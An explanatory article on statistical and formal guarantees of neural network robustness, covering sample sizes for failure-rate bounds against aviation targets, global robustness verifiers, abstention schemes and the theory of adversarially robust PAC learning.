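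An attacker can also make a rare failure common. The failure rate covers attackers who are given a randomly drawn input and can alter it by up to r, since robustness at x covers every such alteration, but it doesn't cover attackers who choose which input to start from. Someone who can search through a million naturally occurring images will probably find a failure if the rate is above one in a million. In the cube construction, an attacker who knows the wide network doesn't have to search, because they can calculate the corners of its cube from the biases. No sample size helps against this attacker, because the bound applies only to randomly drawn inputs.

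Some industries tolerate only very low failure rates. The US rule for the systems of large aircraft (reproduced by CustomsMobile) requires every catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable". *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator's guidance on complying with this rule, defines such terms numerically. Sofema Aviation (2024), a training company, puts "extremely improbable" on the order of 10^−9 or less per flight hour. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, this target was set after aircraft systems had caused about four accidents per 10 million flight hours, and the objective became less than one. Dividing that objective among an assumed 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident on a large aircraft gives each a limit of 10^−9 per hour.

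If a perception network had to meet these targets on its own, the sample sizes at 95% confidence would be as follows.

| Severity of the failure condition | Highest rate per flight hour | Samples if the network processes one input per hour | Samples if it processes one input per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 10^−5 | 300,000 | 1.1 billion |
| Hazardous | 10^−7 | 30 million | 110 billion |
| Catastrophic | 10^−9 | 3 billion | 11 trillion |

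The single moved vertex meets the catastrophic target when n is at least 29 with one input per hour, or at least 41 with one input per second. For inputs as large as images, even this very strict standard would therefore not require anyone to find the vertex.

A regulator would need to know less about the network than the table suggests, because an unstable input leads to an accident only if it is perturbed in a harmful direction and the rest of the aircraft lets the error through. The US rule also requires that no single failure result in a catastrophic condition. Suppose that a second system misses only one in 10,000 of the network's errors and fails independently of the network. With one input per hour, the network then needs a failure rate of at most 10^−5, which takes about 300,000 clean samples to show. The hard part is then showing that the two systems fail independently.

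### Which samples count as fresh

The calculation assumes that the network was fixed before the samples were drawn, so it doesn't apply to training data. In the extreme case, a network could be robust in a small ball around every training input and fragile almost everywhere else. Every training input would be certified, but the failure rate on new inputs would be close to 100%. Zargarbashi and colleagues express the requirement as exchangeability, which means that the order of the data carries no information. They require calibration data held out from training because training inputs and new inputs are no longer exchangeable once we know the network.

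The wide network in the cube theorem does not depend on the training inputs, so even they count as fresh data. The probability of a clean sample therefore has the same form as in the zero-failure rule.

Samples can also fail to be fresh because they depend on each other. A hundred seconds of video at 30 frames per second contains 3,000 images, but consecutive frames are almost identical, so they provide much less information about the failure rate than 3,000 independent scenes would.

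An engineer who has used validation data to choose a network can compensate with a larger sample. Suppose 100 networks all have a failure rate of 0.1%. Each has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 checks without a failure, so on average five will pass by luck. An engineer who picks one of these gets a network that is no more reliable than the rest. Choosing the best of several random seeds has the same effect.

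The correction uses the union bound, by which the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If the bound for each of K networks fails with probability at most b/K, then all K bounds hold with probability at least 1 − b. The bound for the chosen network therefore holds with at least that probability, however the engineer chose it. In the formulas, ln(1/b) becomes ln(K/b).

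| Networks compared on the validation set (K) | Samples for an error of at most 0.01 (Hoeffding) | Samples for a failure rate below 0.1% if none fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 26,500 | 5,300 |
| 100 | 38,000 | 7,600 |
| 1,000 | 49,500 | 9,900 |

The number of extra samples needed grows only with the logarithm of K. The K networks must not depend on the validation data, so the bound does not cover another network trained after an engineer has looked at the results. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies this scheme to prompts instead of networks. It produces N candidate prompts from resampled training data, computes a Clopper–Pearson bound for each on separate certification data, and divides the error probability among the N candidates. It then chooses among the prompts whose bound is low enough, and the guarantee still holds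 for the chosen prompt.

Alternatively, one can choose the network on one dataset and certify it on another. Then K no longer matters, and 15,000 samples in the second set are enough. With 38,000 samples in total, this leaves 23,000 for choosing among the 100 networks.

One can even treat training as a choice among all the networks that a computer can represent. For a small network with 272,000 parameters of 32 bits each, K is 2^8,704,000, and Hoeffding's inequality requires about 30 billion samples for an error of 0.01. This number does not depend directly on n, but it is far too large to be useful for a network trained on 50,000 images.

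### A guarantee for every radius and confidence level at once

The engineer can also choose the radius r after seeing the results, by computing the exact radius of robustness at each of M fresh samples and taking the smallest. The zero-failure rule still applies without any correction. More than a share p of future inputs can have a radius below r only if none of the M samples came from the least robust share p of the distribution, which again has probability at most (1 − p)^M.

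*Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) also considers the network's confidence in its prediction. The softmax function turns the class scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the confidence is the number for the predicted class. Inputs near a decision boundary usually have low confidence, so an operator could set the system not to act on them. The operator would then want to know how often a confident prediction is fragile.

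The method first maps each input to a point in a plane. The coordinates are the input's robustness (its distance to the nearest input of another class) and the network's confidence in its classification. For any thresholds ρ and κ, the counterexamples are the inputs with robustness below ρ and confidence of at least κ, so they lie in a quarter of the plane with its corner at (ρ, κ). With thresholds of 0.05 and 0.9, for example, a counterexample is an input that the network classifies with at least 90% confidence even though a change of less than 0.05 can alter its class.

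For one pair of thresholds fixed in advance, the zero-failure rule would be enough. To cover all pairs together, Blohm and colleagues use an ε-net. Here ε is a small probability, unrelated to the cube. A set of points is an ε-net for a family of regions if it contains at least one point from every region with probability ε or more. So if the sample is an ε-net for the quarter-planes, any quarter-plane that contains no sampled point has probability below ε.

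How large a random sample must be to form an ε-net depends on the VC dimension of the regions. This is the size of the largest set of points from which the regions can pick out every possible subset. For the quarter-planes it is 2. If one input is both more robust and more confident than another, suitable thresholds can select either one alone, both or neither. With three inputs this always fails for some subset: a quarter-plane that contains the most robust and the least confident of them also contains the third. The input dimension plays no part, because the family of regions lives in the plane of robustness and confidence. With an error probability of b/2 for this step, the required sample size is the smallest M that satisfies

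M ≥ (2/(ε ln 2)) · (ln(2/b) + 2 ln(2M) − ln(1 − e^(−Mε/8))).

M appears on both sides, so we solve for it numerically. For ε = 10^−4 and b = 0.01, M is 989,534, and for ε = 0.0025 it is 31,635.

A quarter-plane may be empty only because the network is rarely that confident. The last step therefore finds a confidence level κ_max that at least a share p_min of all inputs exceeds, again with error probability b/2. In the larger sample, with p_min = 0.01, about 13,100 images lie above this level, which is somewhat more than 1% of the sample to allow for sampling error. The main theorem combines the two steps. With probability at least 1 − b, the following holds for every ρ and every κ up to κ_max: if the sample contains no counterexample for (ρ, κ), then among future inputs with confidence of at least κ, the share with robustness below ρ is less than ε/p_min.

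At the highest confidence levels, this limit is 0.0001/0.01 = 1% with the larger sample and 5% with the smaller one, for which p_min = 0.05. Where half of all inputs are confident enough, the larger sample gives a limit of 0.02%. For a single pair of thresholds, ε = 10^−4 and b = 0.01, the zero-failure rule would need about 46,000 samples. Being able to choose any pair afterwards therefore takes 21 times as many. If 1,000 pairs were fixed in advance, the union bound would need about 115,000 samples.

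The result is a lookup table that gives, for a new input with confidence κ, the smallest robustness found among sampled inputs with confidence of at least κ. This is a statistical statement about a group of inputs and does not prove that the new input is robust. Blohm and colleagues show that a future input's robustness falls below its value in the table with probability less than ε times the number of steps in the table. The largest table in their experiments had 60 steps, which gives a bound of 0.6%.

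### How well the guarantee held on test images

The team trained 40 networks with up to 9.5 million parameters on CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits), half of them with adversarial training. In most trials they measured robustness with an attack algorithm that takes many small steps. This attack can miss the nearest counterexample, so these trials measure robustness only against that attack. In the other trials they used a sound verification tool, which is slower, so they used the smaller sample size. On one desktop machine, a run with 31,635 images took about four hours for the larger MNIST network. At that speed, the 3 billion certificates for the catastrophic aviation target would take about 44 years.

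In 211 of 230 trials, the 10,000 test images agreed with the guarantee at every confidence level. The other 19 trials violated it, though the theorem allows the guarantee to fail in only about 1% of trials, which would be two or three. Blohm and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is chance in the test itself, because only about 130 test images remain at the highest confidence level and two fragile ones are enough to exceed the 1% limit. The second is that the samples did not quite come from the distribution of the test images. Five of the six violations for one type of MNIST network came from the same validation split, and the team saw something similar for one type of CIFAR-10 network. Leaving out both groups, they count 5 violations in 180 trials, or 2.8%. This is closer to 1%, but they chose which groups to leave out after seeing the results.

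The second explanation seems the more important one, because the samples were not independent draws. The researchers held out a fifth of the training images, picked from these at random and added Gaussian noise to each copy. For CIFAR-10 this means 10,000 different photographs, each used about 99 times. If we count only the photographs, the formula gives ε ≈ 0.7% in place of 0.01%, and with p_min = 0.01 the limit on fragile confident predictions rises from 1% to 72%. The high rate of agreement is encouraging evidence about these networks, but the stated guarantee applies to the distribution of noisy copies. (The paper also proves a version of the theorem whose limit widens with the distance between the two distributions.)

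### Guarantees for a population of prompts

The same reasoning works when the certificates themselves are only probabilistic. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* considers random changes to a prompt, such as typing errors or a different layout. A certificate for one prompt states that the model answers correctly after a random change with probability at least 1 − φ. The paper then draws m prompts independently from a distribution and counts the number s that receive a certificate. With probability at least 1 − ψ, a new prompt with a random change receives a correct answer with probability of at least

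(1 − φ) · (s/m − √(ln(2/ψ)/(2m))),

or zero if this is negative. The second factor is Hoeffding's lower limit on the share of certifiable prompts, and the first allows for wrong answers to certified ones. Nobody has to certify the new prompt, or even see its unaltered version.

In the experiments, φ was 0.1 and ψ was 0.05. For changes of layout, the average guarantee was only 2.0% for the model Qwen-3-8B and 0.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. Correcting the average shift that such changes cause in each model's scores raised the guarantees to 37.9% and 8.4% respectively. These guarantees are still weak, since several of the tasks have only two possible answers and guessing would be right half the time on those tasks.

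Part of the weakness comes from the sample size. Each task had 200 prompts, of which 15% were held out, so m was 30. At that size, Hoeffding's inequality subtracts 25 percentage points from the certified share. Even if all 30 prompts had received a certificate, the guarantee would have been only 68%, compared with 81% under the exact binomial bound. With 1,000 held-out prompts, Hoeffding's inequality would allow a guarantee of up to 86%, close to the 90% ceiling set by φ.

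Zargarbashi and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee for future inputs that needs fewer samples. They replace a computationally heavy certificate with a faster test and limit how often the test approves an input whose prediction an attacker has changed. They tune the test on held-out inputs by conformal risk control, a method that limits the average error over all possible calibration sets. In its basic form, without an attacker, M calibration inputs with no false approval give an average rate of at most 1/(M + 1). A limit of 0.1% therefore takes 999 inputs, a third of what the zero-failure rule requires at 95% confidence. However, the rate can exceed the limit for the calibration set an engineer happens to draw, or for a particular class of inputs.

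## What would it take to rule out failure on every possible input?

Ruling out failure on every possible input would take a proof based on the network's weights and a rule that lets the network abstain (decline to predict) near its decision boundary. Certifying inputs one at a time would not be enough, because covering the space of even small images would take more certificates than anyone could ever compute.

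A classifier f has global robustness at radius r on a region if f(x) = f(x′) for every two inputs x and x′ in the region that are at most r apart. This definition does not depend on the data distribution, so a failure counts even if no real input is ever near it.

### Why a classifier with two classes always fails somewhere

In *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) fit a linear classifier to five single-number training inputs. The inputs 0, 0.3 and 0.4 belong to class 0, and 0.7 and 1 belong to class 1. The classifier labels all five correctly and switches class at 0.6946. The nearest training input, 0.7, is 0.0054 away, so all five are robust at a radius of 0.005. But the input 0.6946 is not robust at any radius, and at radius 0.005 no input between 0.6896 and 0.6996 is robust.

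The same happens in any dimension, because every path between two inputs of different classes has to cross the boundary. It also happens with digital images, whose pixels have a limited number of brightness steps. Changing one pixel by one step at a time can turn any image into any other, and if the two images have different classes, at least one of these steps must change the class. A classifier that uses two classes therefore can't be globally robust at any radius that allows a single step.

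Izza and Marques-Silva also searched for such failures in 13 binarized networks trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Binarized networks restrict their internal values so that logical solvers can handle them. The solver received two copies of a network and looked for two inputs that differ in a single number but get different classes. It found a pair for every network, in at most 158 seconds. The search allowed any inputs, so the pairs need not look like digits or photographs.

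They conclude that certifying robustness is futile, and write that "any classifier declared local robust is guaranteed not to be so". This conclusion is too strong, because although every such classifier has some fragile input, the certificate for 0.7 at radius 0.005 is still valid. Their proof rules out one fixed radius that holds at every input, but certificates with a radius computed separately for each input don't depend on one. The proof also requires a connected region. If the classes of real data lie far apart, as Yang and colleagues measured for four image datasets, the boundary can run through the gap between them and leave every real input robust.

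### Abstaining near the boundary

The usual remedy is to change the requirement to let the classifier abstain. Brau and colleagues describe GloRo, a training method that adds an "abstain" class to the network. At each input, this class's score is the runner-up's score plus √2·L·r, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant. The network therefore abstains whenever the top score's lead is too small to certify a radius of r. Two inputs that receive different ordinary classes must then be more than 2r apart, because otherwise their midpoint would lie in both certified balls and have two classes at once. In the one-number example with r = 0.005, the classifier would abstain between 0.6896 and 0.6996 and still answer on all five training inputs.

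A second remedy uses the network's confidence. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber et al., 2026) compares two versions. The older, asymmetric version requires that no small change to an input turn a confident prediction into a different one, even if the network has low confidence in the new class. The paper's symmetric version requires two nearby inputs to get the same class only if the network is confident about both. This suits systems that send low-confidence predictions to a person.

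Suppose a network with two classes computes the score 10·(x − 0.7) and has confidence 1/(1 + e^(−|score|)). It is at least 90% confident when x is below 0.48 or above 0.92. At this threshold, the symmetric property holds for any radius below 0.44 and the asymmetric one for any radius below 0.22. If we multiply the score by 100, the gap between the confident regions shrinks to 0.0044, although the boundary doesn't move. If we instead divide the original score by 100, the network is never 90% confident between 0 and 1, and both properties hold trivially. A network that always abstains is also trivially globally robust. Either guarantee is useful only if the network gives confident answers on most real inputs, and we need fresh data to show that it does.

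### How many certified balls would cover the input space?

The certified balls around a finite number of inputs can't cover the whole space if the classifier has two classes. Certified balls that overlap have the same class, so a finite number of them that covers a connected region can contain only one class. They can cover at most the part of the space away from the boundary between the classes, and even that would take a prohibitive number of balls.

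If each input consists of n numbers between 0 and 1, ℓ2 balls of the usual radius, r = 36/255 (about 0.141), can cover the whole input space. One way is to divide the space into a grid of small cubes and centre a ball on each. A ball contains its cube if half the cube's diagonal is at most r, so the cube's side can be at most 2r/√n. Any arrangement, grid or not, needs a minimum number of balls, because their volumes must add up to at least 1, the volume of the space.

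| Input dimension n | Cubes along each axis | Balls in the grid | Fewest balls that any arrangement could need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 16 |
| 10 | 12 | 62 billion | 120 million |
| 784 | 100 | 10^1568 | 5 × 10^1319 |

The number of balls needed also grows exponentially with dimension under other distances. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 is a cube with side 0.2, so five fit along each axis of the unit cube. Covering the unit cube therefore takes 25 balls in two dimensions, 9.8 million in ten, and about 10^548 in 784, which is the number of pixels in each of MNIST's 60,000 training images.

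Covering the space also does not guarantee the full radius at every input, because the guaranteed radius shrinks with distance from the certified input. It falls to zero at the corners of a grid cube. To guarantee a radius of 0.141 everywhere with this grid, each certificate would need a radius of 0.282.

Almost all of the 784-dimensional space consists of images that look like noise, so one may want to cover only the inputs that occur. Suppose these lie on a flat surface of dimension k with sides of length 1. The grid then only has to cover this surface, so the number of balls does not depend on n. It takes 343 balls for k = 3, 32,768 for k = 5 and 62 billion for k = 10. If the inputs can lie up to 0.1 away from the surface, each ball covers a smaller patch of it, and the number for k = 5 rises to about 250,000. With sides of length 10, a ten-dimensional surface needs 3 × 10^20 balls. Real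 data presumably lie near curved surfaces whose dimension nobody knows exactly, and the count assumes that no future input lies further from the surface than the balls reach.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, consider robustness on every input unrealistic for many applications and don't try to cover the whole input space. They define the meaningful inputs with a probabilistic program, which generates new examples of a class from random choices. They estimate how often the network fails on these examples, using Hoeffding's inequality to set the sample size. This bounds the failure rate on generated inputs but doesn't rule out failures.

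### Testing one input with random noise

A second exponential concerns the perturbations of a single input, not the number of inputs. Suppose an engineer has no certifier, so they add random noise to an image many times and check whether the class changes. Sutton and colleagues calculate how rarely this finds a nearby boundary. If the image lies at distance a from a flat boundary and the noise comes uniformly from a ball of radius s around it, with s at least a, the share of noisy copies that cross the boundary is at most

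½ · (1 − a²/s²)^(n/2).

With noise up to twice the distance to the boundary, this limit is 0.375 for n = 2, 0.12 for n = 10 and 5 × 10^−50 for n = 784. At n = 784, a random perturbation of length 2a typically moves the image only about 2a/√784, or 0.07a, along the shortest path to the boundary, whereas an attacker moves it the full 2a in that direction.

The team also repeated the earlier CIFAR-10 comparison of attacks and noise on Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), German traffic signs, and two ready-made ImageNet networks. For clothing and traffic signs, each network separated two classes, and the figures are medians over the pairs of classes the team tested.

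| Test images | n | Attack succeeds | Noise also succeeds, up to 2 times the attack's size | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | not measured | not measured | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.1% | not measured | not measured | 1.4% |

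The last three columns give shares of the images on which the attack succeeded. Noise misses most of these images even at five times the attack's size, but it succeeds much more often than the formula predicts. If the boundaries were flat, 2,000 perturbations of up to five times the attack's size would succeed on at most 0.01% of the Fashion-MNIST images, but they succeeded on 13.4%. On ImageNet, the formula predicts practically no successes. Either the boundaries curve towards the images, or the attack often overlooked a closer part of the boundary. Either way, the exponential formula overstates how hard it is to find failures in these networks with noise.

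Sutton and colleagues trace the effect to the gap between the data and the boundary. In one of their models, each class fills half of a ball and the boundary runs between the two flat faces. The chance that noise changes a class shrinks exponentially with the dimension n if a fixed gap separates the halves, but stays roughly constant if they touch. A small margin is therefore enough to hide a vulnerability from random tests without protecting the input against an attacker. Training with noise did not help much either, as CIFAR-10 networks trained with large random perturbations remained about as vulnerable to attacks and lost a lot of accuracy.

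The paper also argues that certification methods based on random noise need exponentially many samples. This doesn't follow for randomized smoothing. Its certificate applies to the vote over noisy copies of the input, so it doesn't have to search for a perturbation that breaks the original classifier. Smoothing adds noise with standard deviation σ to each of the input's n numbers, so the total length of the noise is about σ√n and grows with the dimension. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance a, the share of copies that cross it is Φ(−a/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For a = 0.141 and σ = 0.25 this is 29%, whatever n is, and a few thousand copies are enough to estimate it. At n = 784, however, the noise has a typical length of 7, about fifty times the distance to the boundary. The original classifier must still recognise images under that much noise, which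 reduces accuracy.

To find rarer failures, Li, Zhao and their coauthors use adaptive multi-level splitting. It starts with random perturbations and keeps those that bring another class closest to being predicted. It then makes slightly altered copies of these and repeats the selection until some change the predicted class. The probability of a failure is the product of the shares kept in each round. If each round keeps one perturbation in ten, ten rounds can estimate a probability of about 10^−10, which plain sampling would need billions of perturbations to detect. Even this is too slow for thousands of inputs, so the team runs it on some of them to correct a faster estimate, which assumes that the gap between the top scores is normally distributed. They also accept an input as robust if the share of harmful perturbations is below a chosen threshold, so an attacker could still find a perturbation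 that causes a failure.

### When a certifier can only query the network

Random noise may be a poor choice of test points. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, let the certifier choose its queries. It can obtain the classifier's output for any input, but its only other information is that the classifier belongs to a given family. It must estimate, for any data distribution, how often the classifier is wrong or not robust. Hoeffding's inequality again gives the number of inputs to sample, so the difficulty is checking a single input with finitely many queries.

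Suppose the inputs are points in a plane, the decision boundary is a straight line and the radius is 1. With ℓ1 distance, the allowed perturbations form a diamond. Any line that separates a point in the diamond from the centre also separates a corner from the centre, so the certifier only has to query the centre and the four corners. With ℓ2 distance, the perturbations form a disc, and certification is impossible because, however many points the certifier queries, a line can cut off a thin sliver of the disc that contains none of them.

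The task becomes possible again if the certifier may be slightly imprecise. Suppose it must detect every failure within radius 1 but may also report failures up to radius 1 + γ. It can then query the corners of a regular polygon that fits between the two circles, which takes 8 corners for γ = 0.1 and 23 for γ = 0.01. The shape of the ball matters even more in high dimensions. For flat boundaries with n = 784, the corner method needs 1,568 queries per input with ℓ1 distance, but 2^784 with ℓ∞ distance, because the ℓ∞ ball is a cube.

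Tolerance doesn't help with every family. Consider the classifiers that assign class 1 to a single point p and class 0 to everything else. This family has VC dimension 1, so by the usual measure it is about as simple as a family can be. But any finite set of queries can miss p, which could be inside the ball or far outside it. Ashtiani and colleagues show that certification is possible if every input has a finite "witness set" of points whose classes reveal, for any classifier in the family, whether the input is robust. The corners of the diamond are an example. Nobody knows such a set for an arbitrary neural network, so queries alone can't certify one.

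### Proving a property from the weights

A certifier that can read the network's weights isn't limited to testing points. It can reason about all inputs at once, without any data.

Global verifiers take a trained network and a box of inputs. They typically prove that changing any input in the box by at most r changes no score by more than some amount δ. The predicted class then can't change at an input where the top score leads by more than 2δ, because the top score can fall by at most δ and a rival can rise by at most δ. To prove such a bound, the verifier compares two copies of the network, one for each of two nearby inputs, and bounds the difference between them layer by layer. If the value entering a ReLU unit is 0.3 higher in the second copy, the value leaving it is between 0 and 0.3 higher. The verifier has to allow for this whole range, so the bound gets looser over the layers. Branch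 and bound tightens it by splitting the problem into cases and bounding each one separately.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Tool for Neural Network Global Robustness Certification and Training*, say earlier methods could handle at most several thousand neurons. They tested their own method on networks with 1,400 to more than 10,000 neurons. They also trained networks with a penalty based on the guaranteed limit on the change in output. For one CIFAR-10 network, that limit became more than ten times tighter, but accuracy on test images fell.

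*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits cases by whether a unit's value is higher in the first copy or the second. The tool was tested on 817 problems, on networks with 305 to 9,518 neurons and with time limits from seven minutes to two hours. Together with a simpler verifier that it runs first, it solved only 319 of them. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, each problem covered only a small box around one image, in which no pixel differs from that image by more than 12/256. Filling the space of all 28 by 28 grey images with the largest of these boxes would take 11^784 of them, or about 10^816, which is again too many to check.

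Athavale and colleagues verify much larger regions, but for smaller networks. Their tool, TwoSafe, handles a network with 500 ReLU units, whereas an earlier verifier for confidence-based robustness had reached 15. The network recognises human activities from 561 sensor readings, and TwoSafe covers the whole range of these readings, from −1 to 1. For changes of up to 0.001 in each reading, it proved the symmetric property at 60% confidence in 11 seconds. For changes of up to 0.01, it proved the property at 90% confidence but found a counterexample at 60%. This network's training had penalised large weights, which makes verification easier. On an aircraft collision-avoidance network with only 5 inputs but 300 units in six layers, proving the symmetric property at 60% confidence took almost two hours, even though three of the inputs were confined to narrow ranges.

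TwoSafe also divides regions into smaller ones when its bounds are too loose. The smaller regions have to overlap, because two nearby inputs can lie on opposite sides of a dividing line, and the verifier would miss that pair if it only compared inputs within each region.

| Method | Largest network tested | Inputs covered | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2022 | over 10,000 neurons | the whole input domain | a limit on the change in output |
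| Fukuda and colleagues, 2026 | 9,518 neurons | a small box around one image | a limit on the change in output |
| Athavale and colleagues, 2026 | 500 ReLU units | the whole range of 561 inputs | nearby confident predictions agree |
| Hu and colleagues, 2026 | 1 to 2 billion parameters | every input | a Lipschitz constant of 1 |

The last row is so much larger because these networks don't need a verifier after training. Hu and colleagues build them entirely from 1-Lipschitz layers, which fixes the Lipschitz constant in advance. On ImageNet, their networks improve certified accuracy by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks at an ℓ2 radius of 1. The constant holds even for inputs unlike the training data. However, the certified radius at each input still depends on how far the top score is ahead of the second-highest, so only fresh samples can show how often that lead will be large enough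 on future inputs.

This approach doesn't yet work equally well for every architecture. Attention layers, the central component of the transformers behind current language models, have no finite Lipschitz constant in their standard form. Researchers have designed replacements that have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the standard design for images.

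An error in the single global number also affects every certificate. Many programs estimate a layer's constant by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the layer's weight matrix and approaches the true value from below. If the program stops early and underestimates the constant of each of 20 layers by 1%, it overstates every certified radius by 22%. Brau and colleagues report that a formal check of GloRo's published code uncovered exploitable flaws. In one demonstration, the code certified a network on 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded on more images than the code had left uncertified.

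## How much training data does it take to learn a classifier that stays robust?

In the worst case, learning a robust classifier takes about as many samples as learning an accurate one from the same class of classifiers, a number proportional to the VC dimension of the class. Two papers proved this in August and September 2026. However, a class large enough to guarantee that it contains a robust classifier can have a VC dimension exponential in the input dimension n, which makes the number of samples needed exponential too.

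About 3,000 fresh samples can establish that a finished network's failure rate is below 0.1%. This check can reject a fragile network but does not produce a better one. Learning, by contrast, requires choosing among many classifiers, and as the number of candidates grows, so does the number of fragile ones that look robust on the training data by luck.

### Robust error and the rules for learners

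In learning theory, the robust error of a classifier f is the probability that a random input x with true label y has an allowed perturbation x′ (possibly x itself) for which f(x′) ≠ y. It equals the failure rate plus the share of inputs to which f gives the same wrong label under every allowed perturbation. A classifier that always predicts the same class has a failure rate of zero, but its robust error is 90% on ten equally common classes. The allowed perturbations usually form a ball of radius r around the input, but the theory works for any set, such as all rotations of an image by up to ten degrees.

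The learner starts with a class of classifiers, for example all networks with a given architecture, and M labelled samples. It succeeds if, for every data distribution, the classifier it returns has a robust error of at most p with probability at least 1 − b over the draw of the samples. Researchers call this PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct". In the realisable case, some classifier in the class has a robust error of zero. In the agnostic case there may be no such classifier, and the returned classifier's robust error only has to be within p of the lowest in the class.

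Without perturbations, the required sample size is proportional to the VC dimension. Straight lines can split some sets of three points in a plane in every possible way, but they can't do this for any set of four, so their VC dimension is 3. Linear classifiers on 784 pixels have a VC dimension of 785. Choosing the classifier with the fewest training errors is close to optimal.

The natural extension is robust empirical risk minimisation, which chooses the classifier in the class with the fewest errors on the training data, counting an example as an error if any allowed perturbation of it is misclassified. Adversarial training approximates this for neural networks. Robust empirical risk minimisation is a proper learner, meaning that it always returns a member of the class. An improper learner may return a classifier outside the class, such as the majority vote of several members.

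### Robust on every training input, fragile on new ones

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that robust empirical risk minimisation can fail even in a hypothesis class of VC dimension 1. In one example, 3,000 inputs of class 1 are so far apart that the balls of radius r around them do not overlap. The hypothesis class contains one classifier for each way of selecting 1,000 of these inputs. No two classifiers share a class-0 point. Each classifier assigns class 0 to one point other than the centre in each of its 1,000 selected balls, and class 1 to everything else. It is therefore correct at all 3,000 inputs but not robust at the 1,000 selected ones.

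By construction, no two classifiers assign class 0 to the same point. Labeling two points in all four ways would require one classifier that assigns class 0 to both and another that assigns class 0 only to the first. Both would assign class 0 to the first point, which isn't allowed, so the VC dimension is 1.

Now suppose that the data distribution is uniform over 2,000 of the 3,000 inputs. One classifier in the class is fragile only at the other 1,000, so its robust error is zero. A learner with 1,000 samples sees about 787 different inputs. Robust empirical risk minimisation returns a classifier that is robust at all of them, and a complete certifier would certify the whole training set. But this classifier has 1,000 fragile inputs among the 2,213 that the learner has not seen. Of those 2,213 inputs, 1,213 are in the distribution, but the learner cannot tell which from the sample. On average,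 about 548 of the fragile inputs are therefore in the distribution, which makes the robust error about 27%, although the ordinary error is zero.

Every other proper learner has to make the same guess. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro prove that for each proper learner, there is a distribution of this kind on which its robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. A large enough sample would reveal all 2,000 inputs, so they combine such constructions of every size into one infinite class. This class still has VC dimension 1, but no finite sample is large enough for a proper learner to guarantee low robust error.

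The VC dimension is misleading here because it describes the labels that classifiers assign to individual points, while robustness depends on the labels throughout a ball around each point. For any choice of 1,000 of the 3,000 inputs, the class contains a classifier that is fragile on those inputs and robust on the other 2,000.

This failure is much easier to detect than the one in the cube construction of Bastounis and colleagues. At a failure rate of 27%, ten fresh samples have about a 96% chance of including a fragile one. But an engineer who rejects the network for this reason still has the same class and almost the same data. The classes in the proof are also highly artificial, and Montasser and colleagues leave open whether any interesting class of neural networks behaves like this.

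### How voting removes the weak spots

An improper learner can solve the example by taking a majority vote of three different classifiers from the class. No two of them assign class 0 to the same point, so at least two choose class 1 at every point, and the vote has no fragile inputs. An attacker can tailor a perturbation to a single classifier, but to change a vote, the same perturbation must fool half of the classifiers at once.

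The 2019 paper already used votes among classifiers to prove that every class with a finite VC dimension is robustly learnable, whatever the allowed perturbations. Its learner combines robust minimisers by boosting, which trains classifiers one after another and gives more weight to the examples that earlier ones got wrong. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the learner needs a sample size equal to the VC dimension times the dual VC dimension, divided by p.

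The dual VC dimension swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers. It is the largest number of classifiers in the class for which every combination of predictions occurs at some input. Two lines can cut a plane into four regions, one for each combination of their predictions, but three lines make at most seven of the eight regions they would need. The dual VC dimension of lines in a plane is therefore 2. For other classes, it can be as high as 2^(VC dimension + 1) − 1, which made the 2019 bound exponential in the VC dimension.

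Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, removed the exponential factor in August. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, did so independently in September. In the realisable case, both need a sample size of the order of

(VC dimension + ln(1/b))/p.

| VC dimension | Largest possible dual VC dimension | Leading factor in the 2019 bound | Leading factor in the 2026 bounds |
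|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,047 | 20,470 | 10 |
| 20 | 2.1 million | 42 million | 20 |
| 100 | 2.5 × 10^30 | 2.5 × 10^32 | 100 |

No bound that holds for every choice of allowed perturbations can improve on the new one by more than a constant factor. This is because ordinary learning, the special case in which each input's only allowed perturbation is itself, already requires the same number of samples.

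The two papers differ in the agnostic case. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that the learner's robust error exceeds the best robust error in the class, R, by at most a constant times

√(R·(VC dimension + ln(1/b))/M) + (VC dimension + ln(1/b))/M.

Halving the excess takes about four times as much data if R is 20%, but only twice as much if R is zero. Montasser's agnostic bound has an extra factor of log² M under the square root and doesn't improve when R is small.

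### The leave-one-out argument

Both papers rely on bagging, which trains the same method on many random parts of the data and takes a vote among the resulting classifiers. Hanneke and Shaeiri's version keeps each training example independently with probability 1/2 and runs robust empirical risk minimisation on the examples kept. The exact version runs it on all 2^M subsets.

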